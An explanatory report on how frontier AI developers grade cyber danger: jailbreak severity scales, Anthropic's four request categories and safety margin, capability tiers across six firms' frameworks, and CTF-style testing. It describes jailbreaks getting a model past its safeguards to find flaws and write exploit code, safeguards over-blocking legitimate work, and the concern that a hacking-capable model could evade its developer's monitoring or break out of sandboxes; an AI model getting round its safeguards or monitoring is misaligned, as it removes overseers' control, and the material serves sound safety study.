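# Shared Scales for Grading the Cyber Danger of Frontier AI Models

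## Dual-use cyber skills and what a scale can grade

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models write software well, and the same ability lets them find security flaws in other people's software. Such skills are dual use because they can help a company repair weak points in its own systems or help a criminal find them in someone else's. A request alone does not show which purpose the user has.

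Each developer has graded this danger in its own terms, but in 2026 developers began to draft common ones. Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale in July. In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, released a draft Jailbreak Rating Framework and is taking comments on it until December 21, as Tom's Hardware reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. Both drafts rate ways of getting around a model's safeguards. Developers use other means to judge, separately, how dangerous the model itself is and how dangerous a particular use of it is.

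The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit that works on the safety and security of frontier models. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to the Forum's *Publications*. In June 2026 its executive director, Chris Meserole, named the same six firms as members in *The AI Security Landscape*, his testimony to a US House subcommittee. To join, a firm must be able to build or deploy frontier models at scale, publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing their risks, and commit to at least three years of financial support, according to the Forum's *Membership*. Members' fees pay for the Forum and their representatives make up its operating board, according to its *Our mission*, so a scale from the Forum is one that the developers have drawn up for their own products.

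### One request, two senders

Suppose a volunteer who maintains a small open-source library for opening image files pastes its code into an AI model and asks for a review of its security flaws. The same afternoon, an intruder who wants to get into a hospital's network learns that the hospital's software relies on her library. He copies the public code and sends it to the model with the same request, so the model receives identical text from both of them.

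In both cases the model reports that the library uses the picture size given in the image file without checking it, and that a false size makes the program write data into memory where it does not belong. That mistake is a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone make a system do what its owner never intended. An exploit is the means of using a vulnerability. Here it is an image file that makes the hospital's computer run the intruder's commands when a clerk opens it. Until the maintainer learns of the flaw, it is a zero-day, or 0-day, because she has had no days to repair it. Once she knows, she can publish a corrected version, called a patch. The flaw is then a 1-day, which is publicly known but still open on every machine without the patch.

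Finding, exploiting and recognising flaws are different skills, and a model may be good at one and poor at another. *Offensive Cyber Capabilities Analysis*, a taxonomy from Irregular, a company that evaluates the cyber skills of AI models, separates them. Vulnerability research is finding flaws in code. Exploitation is writing something that works against a flaw, including when the target has defences that interfere. Identification is finding where a known flaw is present, for instance by working out from outside which version of a program a server runs. A maintainer needs only vulnerability research, while an intruder also needs an exploit. An intruder who settles for a 1-day, though, can skip the research and look for hospitals that have been slow to patch.

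Some people write exploits to help protect organisations such as hospitals. A hospital may hire a security firm to break into its systems and report how it got in. The steps of this penetration test look much like those of a real crime, but the hospital has authorised it in a document outside the conversation with the model.

Developers therefore train models to decline some tasks and add safeguard classifiers, which are separate, smaller AI systems that check requests and outputs and block the dangerous ones. A jailbreak is a way of prompting the model that gets past these safeguards. For example, an intruder might present an attack as a series of harmless programming exercises. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) admits that it is probably impossible to make any model fully jailbreak-proof, which is why developers want a way to tell serious jailbreaks from trivial ones.

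### Request, model and jailbreak

A grade of danger can attach to any of three things in this story, and each answers its own question.

One can grade the request: how harmful is this use? Classifiers do this automatically, during each exchange, with only the conversation to go on.

A scale can grade a model by what it could do without safeguards, which developers try to determine by testing. According to *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (Frontier Model Forum, 2026), each member of the Forum has published a safety framework that treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk. These frameworks set capability thresholds, and a developer must add safeguards when a model reaches one and could enable serious harm without them. Company tiers, such as OpenAI's High and Critical, are grades of this kind.

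Alternatively, one can grade an individual jailbreak by what it lets an attacker do that they could not do before. People assign this grade after somebody has found and reported the technique.

The three grades differed in a June 2026 incident, which involved a highly dangerous model, a fairly harmless request and a minor jailbreak. Anthropic had released the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5, with strong safeguards, for general use, and as Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for a small group of trusted partners. Anthropic said Mythos 5 could find and exploit vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards and got it to identify a number of software flaws. Anthropic regarded the request as routine defensive work, much like the maintainer's code review. The jailbreak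 succeeded but unlocked little, because several weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws when Anthropic tried them. The incident nonetheless led to US export controls and a suspension of both models.

Anthropic was grading its own product, and one detail doesn't fit well with the word "routine". In one case Fable 5 also produced code that demonstrated how to exploit a flaw, and exploit development is on Anthropic's list of high-risk uses. Every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, even the lightweight Claude Haiku 4.5, which is a good reason to give the jailbreak a low grade but doesn't make the request any more innocent.

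The grades can also differ in the opposite direction. A jailbreak that removes every safeguard from a weak model succeeds completely as a bypass but gives a competent attacker almost no help.

### Anthropic's four categories of use

When Fable 5 returned in July 2026, Anthropic published the scheme its classifiers are meant to use to grade requests. The scheme has four categories, each with its own response. IT Brief New Zealand summarised the system as allowing, monitoring or blocking requests.

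| Category | Reason for the grade | Examples | Intended response in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Attackers gain far more than defenders | Ransomware; sabotage of power or water systems; writing or debugging malware; evading antivirus software; moving stolen data out of a network | Block all of it |
| High-risk dual use | High potential for harm, but part of security professionals' daily work | Penetration tests; exploit development; password attacks; moving from machine to machine inside a network; security assessments of industrial control or payment systems; finding flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find | Block, until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to known good actors |
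| Low-risk dual use | Use tends towards defence | Scanning publicly accessible systems; research on people or networks from open sources; finding flaws that other models or tools can already find; testing encryption protocols for research | Allow many requests, but still block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Little or no chance of abuse | Secure coding; debugging; managing patches; analysing logs; taking malware apart to study it; training courses | Allow; a block here is probably an error |

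Anthropic concedes that all security skills are dual use and that defenders regularly practise some of those in the prohibited top category, such as evading detection. It prohibits the skills in that category because their potential for harm is high and they often appear in real attacks. A small change in the task can also move a request from the bottom of the table to the top, as when an analyst asks for help debugging a piece of malware instead of taking it apart.

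Whether a high-risk dual-use request is acceptable depends on who is doing the work and under what authorisation, and a classifier cannot reliably determine either. A hired penetration tester and an intruder can send the same words, so Fable 5 is meant to refuse both, and Anthropic deals with identity separately. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations can apply to its Cyber Verification Program for access to Mythos, which is still the same underlying model as Fable. This arrangement, called trusted access, gives stronger cyber functions only to vetted users. The table is therefore best read as a list of what an unidentified member of the public may ask for, since a request forbidden in Fable can be acceptable from a verified Mythos customer.

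The categories also cover only cybersecurity in a fairly narrow sense. They exclude fraud without malware, cheating in games, web scraping and the theft of cryptocurrency wallets. Separate classifiers block some of these, and Anthropic does not consider others harmful.

### The safety margin

No classifier sorts requests perfectly, so Anthropic has to weigh missing harmful requests against blocking harmless ones. Suppose a hypothetical classifier scores each request from 0 (plainly safe) to 1 (plainly an attack). Most harmful requests score above 0.6, but a few score lower because they are cleverly worded. If Anthropic blocks everything above 0.6, those few get through. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 catches most of them, but also blocks every harmless request that scores between 0.3 and 0.6. Anthropic calls this band the safety margin, and it means a request has to look very clearly safe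 to pass. For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch and expected the extra refusals to frustrate users.

A wider margin also makes it harder for a jailbreak to unlock dangerous behaviour. A weak jailbreak may unlock only requests that Anthropic blocks out of caution, where the answer is very unlikely to do harm. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic placed every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June in the minor group.

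The older Claude Opus 4.8 answers cyber requests that are blocked. CyberScoop described its dual-use cyber skills as impressive but not unique, which makes it a suitable fallback because a blocked attacker gets roughly what he could have had anyway. But legitimate users also get lower-quality results on work that has nothing to do with attacks. TecnoAndroid's *Claude Mythos 5.2 scova più bug* gives the example of users who only asked Fable 5.1 to log in to a cloud server and were diverted to Opus 4.8 for high-risk activity, although Fable had set up the cloud account itself. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) pointed to a measurement of this loss in Anthropic's own results. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below the otherwise identical Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, and the cyber safeguards accounted for the gap on tasks with no cyber content.

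Part of that burden may have been avoidable. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Anthropic maintains that the safeguards are as robust as before. If both statements hold, more than half of the earlier blocks added no protection. But a classifier that let more attacks through would also block fewer requests. TecnoAndroid reported the same figure as a fall in unnecessary blocks, a stronger claim that depends on Anthropic's own claim about robustness.

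### Who gains when a model finds a flaw

Work on vulnerabilities appears in three rows of the table. Repairing a simple or known flaw is benign, finding a flaw that other tools can find is low-risk, and finding one that other widely available models cannot easily find is high-risk. The maintainer's request for a code review could fall under any of the three.

The security community has long held that finding flaws and disclosing them responsibly does more good than harm. Responsible disclosure generally means telling the maintainer first and the public later, so that a patch can be ready. A report to the maintainer of the image library leads to a patch that protects every hospital that installs it, even against intruders who had already found the flaw and kept quiet. An attacker who reads the report learns of a flaw that is already being fixed. Anthropic notes that the US government shares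 this view and has called responsible disclosure "clearly in the national interest" in the vast majority of cases. Meserole applied the idea to AI, telling Congress that frontier systems can act as "friendly attackers" that find weak points before malicious ones do.

Mozilla's work on Firefox gives this view some support. Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead said in a statement carried by Help Net Security that each round of scanning with successive Claude models had left fewer and subtler bugs to find, but that Mythos 5.2 had still found roughly twice as many as Mythos 5.1. A given model seems to gradually run out of flaws it can find, while a stronger model can find new ones. Much therefore depends on who gets to use the stronger model first. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown high-severity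 flaws in Firefox during testing, and OpenAI has restricted that model to approved security customers.

The traditional argument, however, covers only flaws that somebody discloses. An intruder who finds a flaw tells nobody and keeps it as a zero-day. Disclosure also carries a risk, since attackers can sometimes build an exploit from a public report or by studying what a patch changed. They can then use it against systems that haven't installed the patch. Patching is likely to take longest at the small operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government that most concerned Meserole. If models speed up the finding of flaws and nobody speeds up the patching, the number of open 1-days (disclosed flaws not yet patched everywhere) could grow for a while, even if every disclosure is responsible.

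As a compromise, Anthropic allows much ordinary vulnerability finding but blocks the automatic generation of exploits and what it calls "high-uplift" finding. Uplift is what a model adds to an attacker's ability beyond the baseline of tools and models already available. If many widely available models can find the flaw in the image library, a refusal by Fable delays the intruder by a few minutes and may leave the maintainer without a patch. A refusal does more to stop the intruder when only Fable can find the flaw, because he can't get that help elsewhere. This reasoning is sound for attackers but has an uncomfortable result for defenders, because the flaws that only the strongest model can find are also the ones the maintainer is least likely to discover without it.

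It is also hard to say where high uplift begins. When the maintainer submits her code, nobody yet knows whether it contains a beginner's slip or a flaw only a top expert would notice, and her request is worded the same way in either case. A classifier that checks the output has more information, because the output describes the flaw. But to establish that no other widely available model could have found that flaw, someone would have to run those models on the same code. Anthropic did this for the Amazon report during a two-week review, but a classifier probably couldn't do it during a conversation.

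The baseline also changes over time. Several models may be able to find a flaw by winter that only Fable 5 could find in June, and the same request should then drop from high-risk to low-risk. It is also unclear which models count as widely available, since a rival model might be able to find the flaw but have safeguards that block the attempt.

Two results suggest that even a perfectly aimed block on high-uplift finding would affect only a minority of what the strongest model finds. According to Help Net Security, an unnamed security firm told Anthropic that one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos 5.2 found had escaped every other frontier model the firm tried, so at least one other model had caught each of the rest. In Anthropic's own test on 1,829 previously published vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards disabled, rediscovered 81.3%, a difference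 of about 150 flaws. Anthropic made both results public, and models may find previously published flaws more easily than new ones.

In practice, safeguards have to rely on rougher signs of intent. According to TecnoAndroid, Fable 5.2 blocks some vulnerability research that involves binary files, which are compiled programs without their human-written source code. Working from binaries looks like a sensible proxy for intent, since maintainers have their own source code and outsiders often don't. The restriction will also block some defenders, including anyone who checks a purchased product for flaws before installing it.

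Anthropic has also tried to avoid having to draw the line by changing what users receive. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* argues that the riskiest situation is direct access to a model that a malicious user can steer, and that the risk is much lower if users can get only particular outputs, such as a patch or a security alert. Enterprise customers outside the verification programme can therefore use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, which scans code for vulnerabilities and tracks whether the customer has fixed them. Those customers cannot ask it for an exploit. But a patch shows where the flaw was, and anyone can submit the image library's open code, so the provider of such a service still has to know whether the person asking is the one who will make the repair.

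## Capability tiers in the developers' own frameworks

A developer also has to decide how dangerous the model itself is, regardless of who is asking. Developers set out tiers for this danger in their safety frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI published the first of these frameworks in late 2023, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). Each firm writes its own thresholds and judges for itself whether a model has reached them.

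### OpenAI's High and Critical

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI tracks an area only if it could lead to severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A ransomware attack on a single hospital falls far below that threshold. The potential harm must also be new, meaning that nobody could cause it on that scale or at that cost with, for example, the tools available in 2021.

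OpenAI rates a model High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. The model could do this by automating either a whole operation against "reasonably hardened targets", meaning systems with decent defences, or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations.

A model reaches Critical if, with tools but no human intervention, it can develop working zero-day exploits of all severity levels for many hardened real-world critical systems. It also reaches Critical if, given only a general goal such as obtaining a hospital's patient records, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets.

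At the High tier, OpenAI is concerned that automation would increase the volume of familiar attacks and upset the balance between attackers and defenders. The Critical tier covers a danger with no ready precedent, in which one actor could break into military or industrial systems, or into OpenAI's own infrastructure.

For a High model, OpenAI must have strong security controls and must protect against misuse before releasing the model to outsiders. Before using the model on a large scale internally, it must also guard against misalignment, which is when a model acts against its developer's intentions. A model that can hack and act on its own for long periods might get around OpenAI's monitoring, and OpenAI could then lose track of every other risk. A Critical model requires safeguards even during development. In April 2025 OpenAI had not yet specified which safeguards would be sufficient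 for a Critical model, and the framework required it to halt further development until it did. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but OpenAI's leadership can reject its advice.

Neither cyber definition names an attacker. OpenAI's High threshold for biology, by contrast, requires the model to help a "novice" with a basic technical background, and the baseline is the tools available in 2021. The cyber thresholds therefore mostly measure what the model can do, and much less what it adds to existing tools. The phrase "existing bottlenecks" implies a comparison but gives no date. If several rival models have already removed a bottleneck, it is unclear whether the next model to do so has removed an existing one.

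*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from April 2025, called the High threshold vague and the Critical threshold extremely high. It also objected to the emphasis on automation, because AI could make human attackers far more productive well before it automates their work. Suppose a model cuts the time to write an exploit from two weeks to one day but still needs an expert to correct its mistakes. A criminal group with one such expert could produce many more exploits, even though the model has automated very little. OpenAI could still rate that model High, since the framework gives automation only as an example of how a bottleneck might disappear, but the wording doesn't require it to.

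The same commentary considered cyber misuse relatively low-stakes for models that developers host themselves, because people would probably notice small-scale misuse first and the developer could then withdraw the model. This is a fair point about conspicuous crimes like ransomware, but it is less reassuring about an intruder who uses a model to find zero-days and saves them for later.

### A second set of tiers for regulators

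OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) said at the time that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, but the newer document has a separate set of three tiers for cyber offence. Tier 1 covers models that offer no more than public resources do, or that give material technical help to operations using known methods. Tiers 2 and 3 largely repeat the Preparedness Framework's wording for High and Critical.

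This version adds that a Tier 2 model provides "substantial capability uplift to small organizations", so it uses uplift as the measure and specifies who receives it. Under this wording, only the gain to small organizations counts, though a model that greatly increases what a gang of five can do might add little for a skilled state agency.

The two documents also use nearly the same capability descriptions for very different amounts of harm. The Governance Framework covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. The Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses, which makes its financial threshold more than a hundred times as large. One description of a model's abilities is unlikely to mark the right point for both, which suggests that OpenAI chose the wording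 to describe a recognisable stage of capability and did not derive it from an estimate of harm.

The Governance Framework addresses uncertainty more explicitly than the older document. OpenAI treats a single round of test results as a lower bound on what a model can do, since better tools or prompting may bring out more. It has also treated some models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. It took this approach with its Astra model in August 2026, announcing in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability.

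Later that month, OpenAI decided that the framework itself needed changing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) called for an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way. At the end of September, OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its new practices for training runs, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. In mid-November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards by stage, from sandboxes (isolated test environments) during research to protection against misuse after release.

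The old tiers were still in use. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reported in November that OpenAI had rated its new security model Critical. *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*, from the Russian outlet The Insider, explained that a model with this rating can find previously unknown flaws of any severity in many well-protected critical systems and develop working exploits for them without human involvement. That explanation closely matches the April 2025 text.

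OpenAI's plain-language version, in *Path to Astra* (September 2026), is a little looser. There, a Critical model works "without a person guiding each step", which would allow a person to guide some steps. The summary also leaves out the condition that the exploits cover all severity levels. OpenAI was probably simplifying for the public, but readers who compare the two versions could reasonably disagree about whether a model that needs occasional help qualifies.

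### The thresholds at the other five firms

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum published its members' cyber thresholds side by side, as they stood in January. Anthropic's row below gives the wording from just before version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect later in February. For every firm except OpenAI, the last column gives a general rule from mid-2025 that covers all risk areas, not just cyber.

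| Developer and grade | What the model can do | Attacker assumed | Ability or uplift | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: High | Remove bottlenecks to scaling attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets | None named | Mostly ability | Security controls; protection against misuse before release and against misalignment before large-scale internal use |
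| OpenAI: Critical | Develop zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or carry out novel attacks from a general goal | None named | Ability | Halt development until OpenAI has specified sufficient safeguards |
| Google DeepMind: Cyber uplift level 1 | Help with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional expected harm at severe scale | None named | Uplift | Adoption may depend on whether other developers take similar measures |
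| Anthropic: Cyber Operations | Significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive attacks, such as hard-to-detect network intrusions | None named | Either | An assessment that safeguards adequately reduce the risk |
| Meta: Cyber 1 | Take over a corporate-scale network with best-practice protection, automatically and end to end | None named | Outcome, if new | Depends on the risk that remains in the planned form of release |
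| Meta: Cyber 2 | Find and reliably exploit critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software before defenders can patch them | None named | Outcome, if new | As above |
| Meta: Cyber 3 | Cause widespread economic damage through fraud and scams on a large scale | None named | Outcome, if new | As above |
| Microsoft: High | Help create and conduct highly disruptive or destructive attacks, including on critical infrastructure | Low to medium skill | Uplift | Tests before release that safeguards effectively reduce potential harm |
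| Microsoft: Critical | Help find and exploit major vulnerabilities, or enable novel, effective strategies against hardened targets | Low skill for the former; expert and well-resourced for the latter | Uplift | As above |
| Amazon: critical capability threshold | Enable the discovery of new, high-value vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation | Moderate skill, roughly an undergraduate's knowledge of offensive cyber work | Uplift | Safeguards that, for example, stop malicious actors from reliably bringing out the ability |

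Microsoft also has two lower levels. A Low model can collect public information about threats but cannot meaningfully plan or execute an attack. A Medium model helps a low-skilled attacker with simple phishing or choosing targets, but not with carrying out an exploit. Meta's third threshold is unusual because it concerns fraud, which Anthropic left out of the cyber categories it uses to sort requests.

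Where a framework does specify an attacker, it is usually someone with limited skill. The Frontier Model Forum noted that frameworks generally include little about highly skilled, well-resourced groups, although these may be able to do the most harm. Microsoft's Critical level is a partial exception. Focusing on beginners makes sense if the worry is that many more people will become capable of serious attacks, but it can miss a model whose output takes years of experience to apply, even if that model saves an experienced team months of work.

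For frameworks that measure uplift, the choice of baseline can matter as much as the model's ability. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers used different baselines in mid-2025. Anthropic's initial assessments compared a model with what was possible in 2023. Microsoft compared it with the tools available at the time, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Amazon compared it with existing tools and public research. Meta asked whether the model enabled an outcome that nobody could achieve with existing resources, including other frontier models.

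Under these rules, a capable model released in late 2026 would therefore show a great deal of uplift if measured against 2023, but might show almost none if measured against a rival's model from the previous month.

In Amazon's example, a sufficient safeguard must prevent malicious actors from reliably bringing out a dangerous ability. A universal jailbreak is therefore evidence that the safeguard has failed, even though the model's tier has not changed.

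### One test result under six frameworks

Suppose a developer tests a new model on a cyber range, a simulated network where models attempt multi-step attacks. The range imitates a mid-sized company's network, but it has no active defenders and some machines lack recent patches. In three runs out of ten, the model gets from an employee's computer to the main customer database without human help. Nobody has tried the model against a hardened system in actual use.

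At a success rate of three in ten, an attacker who tries five times has about an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of succeeding at least once, if each attempt is independent and nobody notices the failures. The chance could be much lower against an alert defender, since the first failure might reveal the attacker. None of the thresholds in the table specifies a success rate, so each developer would have to decide whether three in ten is enough to meet its threshold.

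OpenAI would probably rate this model High because it has automated an operation from start to finish. The main doubt is whether a partly patched network with no defenders counts as "reasonably hardened". OpenAI could argue that it doesn't, and that an operation that fails seven times in ten removes no bottleneck. Under the Governance Framework, the model would probably be Tier 2, provided small organisations would gain substantially from using it.

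Critical is hard to rule out, because both routes to it involve hardened targets and nobody has tested the model against any. A reviewer who followed OpenAI's practice with Astra might treat the model as Critical until better tests ruled it out. Another might object that this would put almost every untested model in the top tier, and might want some positive evidence first, such as strong results on the hardest available tests. OpenAI did have such evidence for Astra, whose early evaluations showed significant advances.

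Meta's Cyber 1 describes almost the same event as the test, but in a network with best-practice protection, such as full patching and multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password). The simulated company had unpatched machines, so the model has not reached Cyber 1. If the model succeeded again after the developer installed the patches and added multi-factor authentication, Meta would have much better grounds for concluding that it had. Meta would still have to consider whether another frontier model could already do the same.

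A model that gets through a company network probably doesn't meet Amazon's threshold, which is about discovering new, high-value vulnerabilities. A model can get through a network using only stolen passwords and known flaws. That assessment would change if the model had found a zero-day along the way, so the developer needs to read the logs of the successful runs as well as count the runs.

Microsoft's wording, taken literally, could put the model in Critical even though it doesn't clearly meet the description of High. The model is clearly past Medium, because it executes attacks. To be High, it would have to help people of low to medium skill carry out highly disruptive or destructive attacks, and copying a customer database may not be disruptive enough. But one route to Critical requires only meaningful uplift to a low-skilled person's ability to find and exploit major vulnerabilities,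 with no mention of hardened targets or destruction. The model would qualify by that route if a beginner could start it with a short instruction and it exploited major flaws on its way to the database. Microsoft presumably meant each level to be harder to reach than the one below it.

Google DeepMind's threshold concerns additional expected harm, so the test alone would not settle whether the model meets it. Somebody would also have to estimate how many more high-impact attacks would happen because of the model and how much damage they would do. Two analysts could agree on every detail of the ten runs and still disagree about that estimate.

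Anthropic's January 2026 wording leaves different questions open. The model automated a network intrusion, but Anthropic's threshold covers sophisticated and destructive attacks, and one of its examples is an extensive, hard-to-detect intrusion. The simulated network had no defenders, so the test gives almost no information about detection.

The same ten runs could therefore lead to no grade at Amazon and, on a literal reading, to the top grade at Microsoft. Some of this disagreement comes from gaps in the test that a better-protected range with active defenders would partly close. The rest would remain even with perfect tests, because Amazon is concerned with new vulnerabilities, Meta with the takeover of a protected network, and Google DeepMind with expected harm.

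### What the Forum's members agreed on

The Forum has tried to bring these frameworks closer together through a series of reports based on discussions among its members. The June 2025 report dealt with all the risks in the frameworks. Each member's framework covered at least two of three areas: chemical, biological and similar weapons, advanced cyber threats, and advanced autonomous behaviour by AI systems.

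The Frontier Model Forum also described two decisions that the frameworks have in common. A developer first decides whether the model has reached a capability threshold and, if it has, whether the risk is acceptable once safeguards are in place. The tiers in the table mostly concern the first decision. A developer could therefore agree that the model in the example had crossed its threshold and still release it, if the developer believed that its classifiers and access controls were good enough.

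The February 2026 report focused on cyber and found more specific agreement. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the frameworks typically contain some version of two thresholds. A model reaches one when it significantly helps people with limited expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and the other when it can carry out an entire attack without human intervention. The Forum treats full automation as a major step because human attackers need sleep and training, while an autonomous system could work continuously against many targets at once.

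Nearly every member also regarded the discovery of zero-day exploits as an important marker, since prompt patching is no defence against them.

There was some agreement on method as well. A developer should lay out the steps of a plausible attack, identify where attackers tend to get stuck, and check whether the model helps there significantly more than other available resources do. The Forum named five tasks to look at:

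- planning an attack, including collecting information on the target
- discovering a new zero-day exploit
- developing complex malware
- gaining further privileges inside a system
- attacking a hardened target autonomously

Since no single test is likely to settle the matter, members favoured a judgement based on several kinds of evidence together.

The developers also mostly preferred to set thresholds by capability. The computing power used in training is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger. Risk is closer to what people care about, but measuring it means estimating the likelihood and severity of events that haven't happened. Capability is easier to measure than risk and more closely related to danger than computing power. Meta instead starts from harmful outcomes, which links the threshold to real damage but requires realistic scenarios that are difficult to write and test.

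### Why there is still no common threshold

Much of the agreement depends on terms that have no shared definition. Frameworks require "significant", "meaningful" or "material" uplift, and the Frontier Model Forum acknowledged that developers must judge for themselves how much that is. Several thresholds also refer to targets with best-practice or state-of-the-art security, and there is limited consensus on what those terms mean. The members could agree that helping novices is dangerous but disagree about whether a particular model helps them enough to cross a threshold.

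Even a precise definition would not settle whose uplift to count, which the Forum listed as an open question. One model might make each of 10,000 novice attackers slightly more effective, so that hospitals face many more ordinary intrusions. Another might help a single group carry out one enormous attack. A threshold designed for one case could easily miss the other.

Choosing the baseline is harder because the firms compete. A fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2023, keeps the standard clear and stable. But a developer that holds to it may restrict a model even when anyone can get the same abilities from a rival. The Frontier Model Forum warned that this could put careful firms at a disadvantage and might be unsustainable without industry-wide standards.

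The alternative is to count only what each new model adds to what is already available. This is fairer to individual developers, but it allows what the Forum calls "risk creep". Suppose a beginner needs 100 hours to prepare an attack, and each new model cuts the remaining time by a fifth. A reviewer who compares each model with the one before may see a small improvement each time and approve them all. After five models the attack takes about 33 hours (100 × 0.8⁵), a two-thirds reduction that no reviewer assessed. A careless developer can also raise the baseline for everyone by releasing a dangerous model first.

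Several firms made their safeguards partly conditional on what others do. In mid-2025 OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its requirements if another company had verifiably released a similarly capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to confirm that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce it publicly, and still keep stronger safeguards than the competitor. Anthropic had a similar provision, which could apply even when a competitor was only about to pass a threshold. Google argued that some measures have much less social value if only one firm adopts them.

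These provisions give each firm a reason to want common rules, since none wants to bear the burden alone. They also make common rules harder to write, because a shared capability threshold would achieve little if each firm could respond to it differently depending on its rivals. The members would probably have to agree on safeguards and exceptions together. The Forum suggested that developers might commit to being at least as strict as the current industry baseline and share enough information about their safeguards for others to check. That would discourage firms from falling behind, but if the whole industry became less strict, the minimum would fall too.

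The Frontier Model Forum's reports were also limited to surveying what members already did. Their comparison of cyber thresholds included only those "where there is consensus", so the full frameworks may well differ by more than the table suggests. In June 2025 the Forum added that developers should not decide alone how much risk is acceptable in exchange for the benefits of AI. In its view, that decision needs public debate and suitable governance, which an agreement among six companies could not provide.

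## How offensive cyber capability is tested

Developers and outside testers check whether a model has reached a capability threshold mainly by having it attempt attacks in a controlled setting. The tests range from short puzzles to break-ins on real phones and databases. Realistic tests give better evidence about real attacks, but they take longer to build and make models harder to compare.

Many of the public results come from Irregular and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI, a government body set up in 2023, often gets access to models before they launch, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

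### Capture-the-flag puzzles

The most common test is the capture-the-flag challenge, or CTF, which security specialists also use for practice. The tester hides a "flag", usually a random string of characters, where only an intruder could read it. For example, a website might keep the flag in its database and pass whatever a visitor types into the search box straight to that database. A model can then make the site display the flag by typing database code instead of a search term.

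*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa et al., 2025) describes how Google DeepMind ran such tests on its Gemini 2.0 Flash model. A controlling program gave the model the attacker's goal, details of the system and instructions for using a command line. The model wrote a command, the system ran it, and the program returned the output so that the model could choose its next command. Gemini had up to 30 commands per attempt and succeeded if the flag appeared in a command, its output or the model's own text. The flag was a random string that the model couldn't guess, so nobody had to judge the quality of the attack.

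AISI has a suite of such tasks at four levels of difficulty. The easiest are suited to someone technical who knows little about security, such as a data analyst, and the hardest usually require deep expertise. The tasks cover skills such as attacking websites, breaking encryption and working out what a compiled program does. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of the expert-level tasks, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

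CTFs also make it easy to compare models, because every model attempts the same tasks. AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open model, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the most cyber-capable models from four months earlier. Results like this help establish the baseline for uplift.

A good score on a capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge shows that a model has a particular skill, but it is much weaker evidence that the model could carry out a whole attack. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that a company may have thousands of connected machines, while a CTF usually has one or a handful. An intruder in a company's network has to decide which machines are worth attacking, a decision that is largely absent from a CTF.

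### Finding and exploiting known flaws

A somewhat more realistic test uses real software in a version with a published vulnerability. Some of these tests measure whether the model can rediscover the flaw, as Anthropic's test of Mythos 5.2 did. In others, the tester tells the model about the flaw and asks for a working exploit. The exploit succeeds if it achieves a specific effect, such as reading a protected file or running a command on the target.

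ExploitBench is a public test of exploit-writing. According to Penligent, a security vendor, OpenAI reports scores of 100% for GPT-6 Astra and 78.5% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Penligent notes that the test doesn't measure whether a model can discover unknown flaws. However, an exploit for a publicly known flaw (a 1-day) is enough to attack a hospital that is slow to patch.
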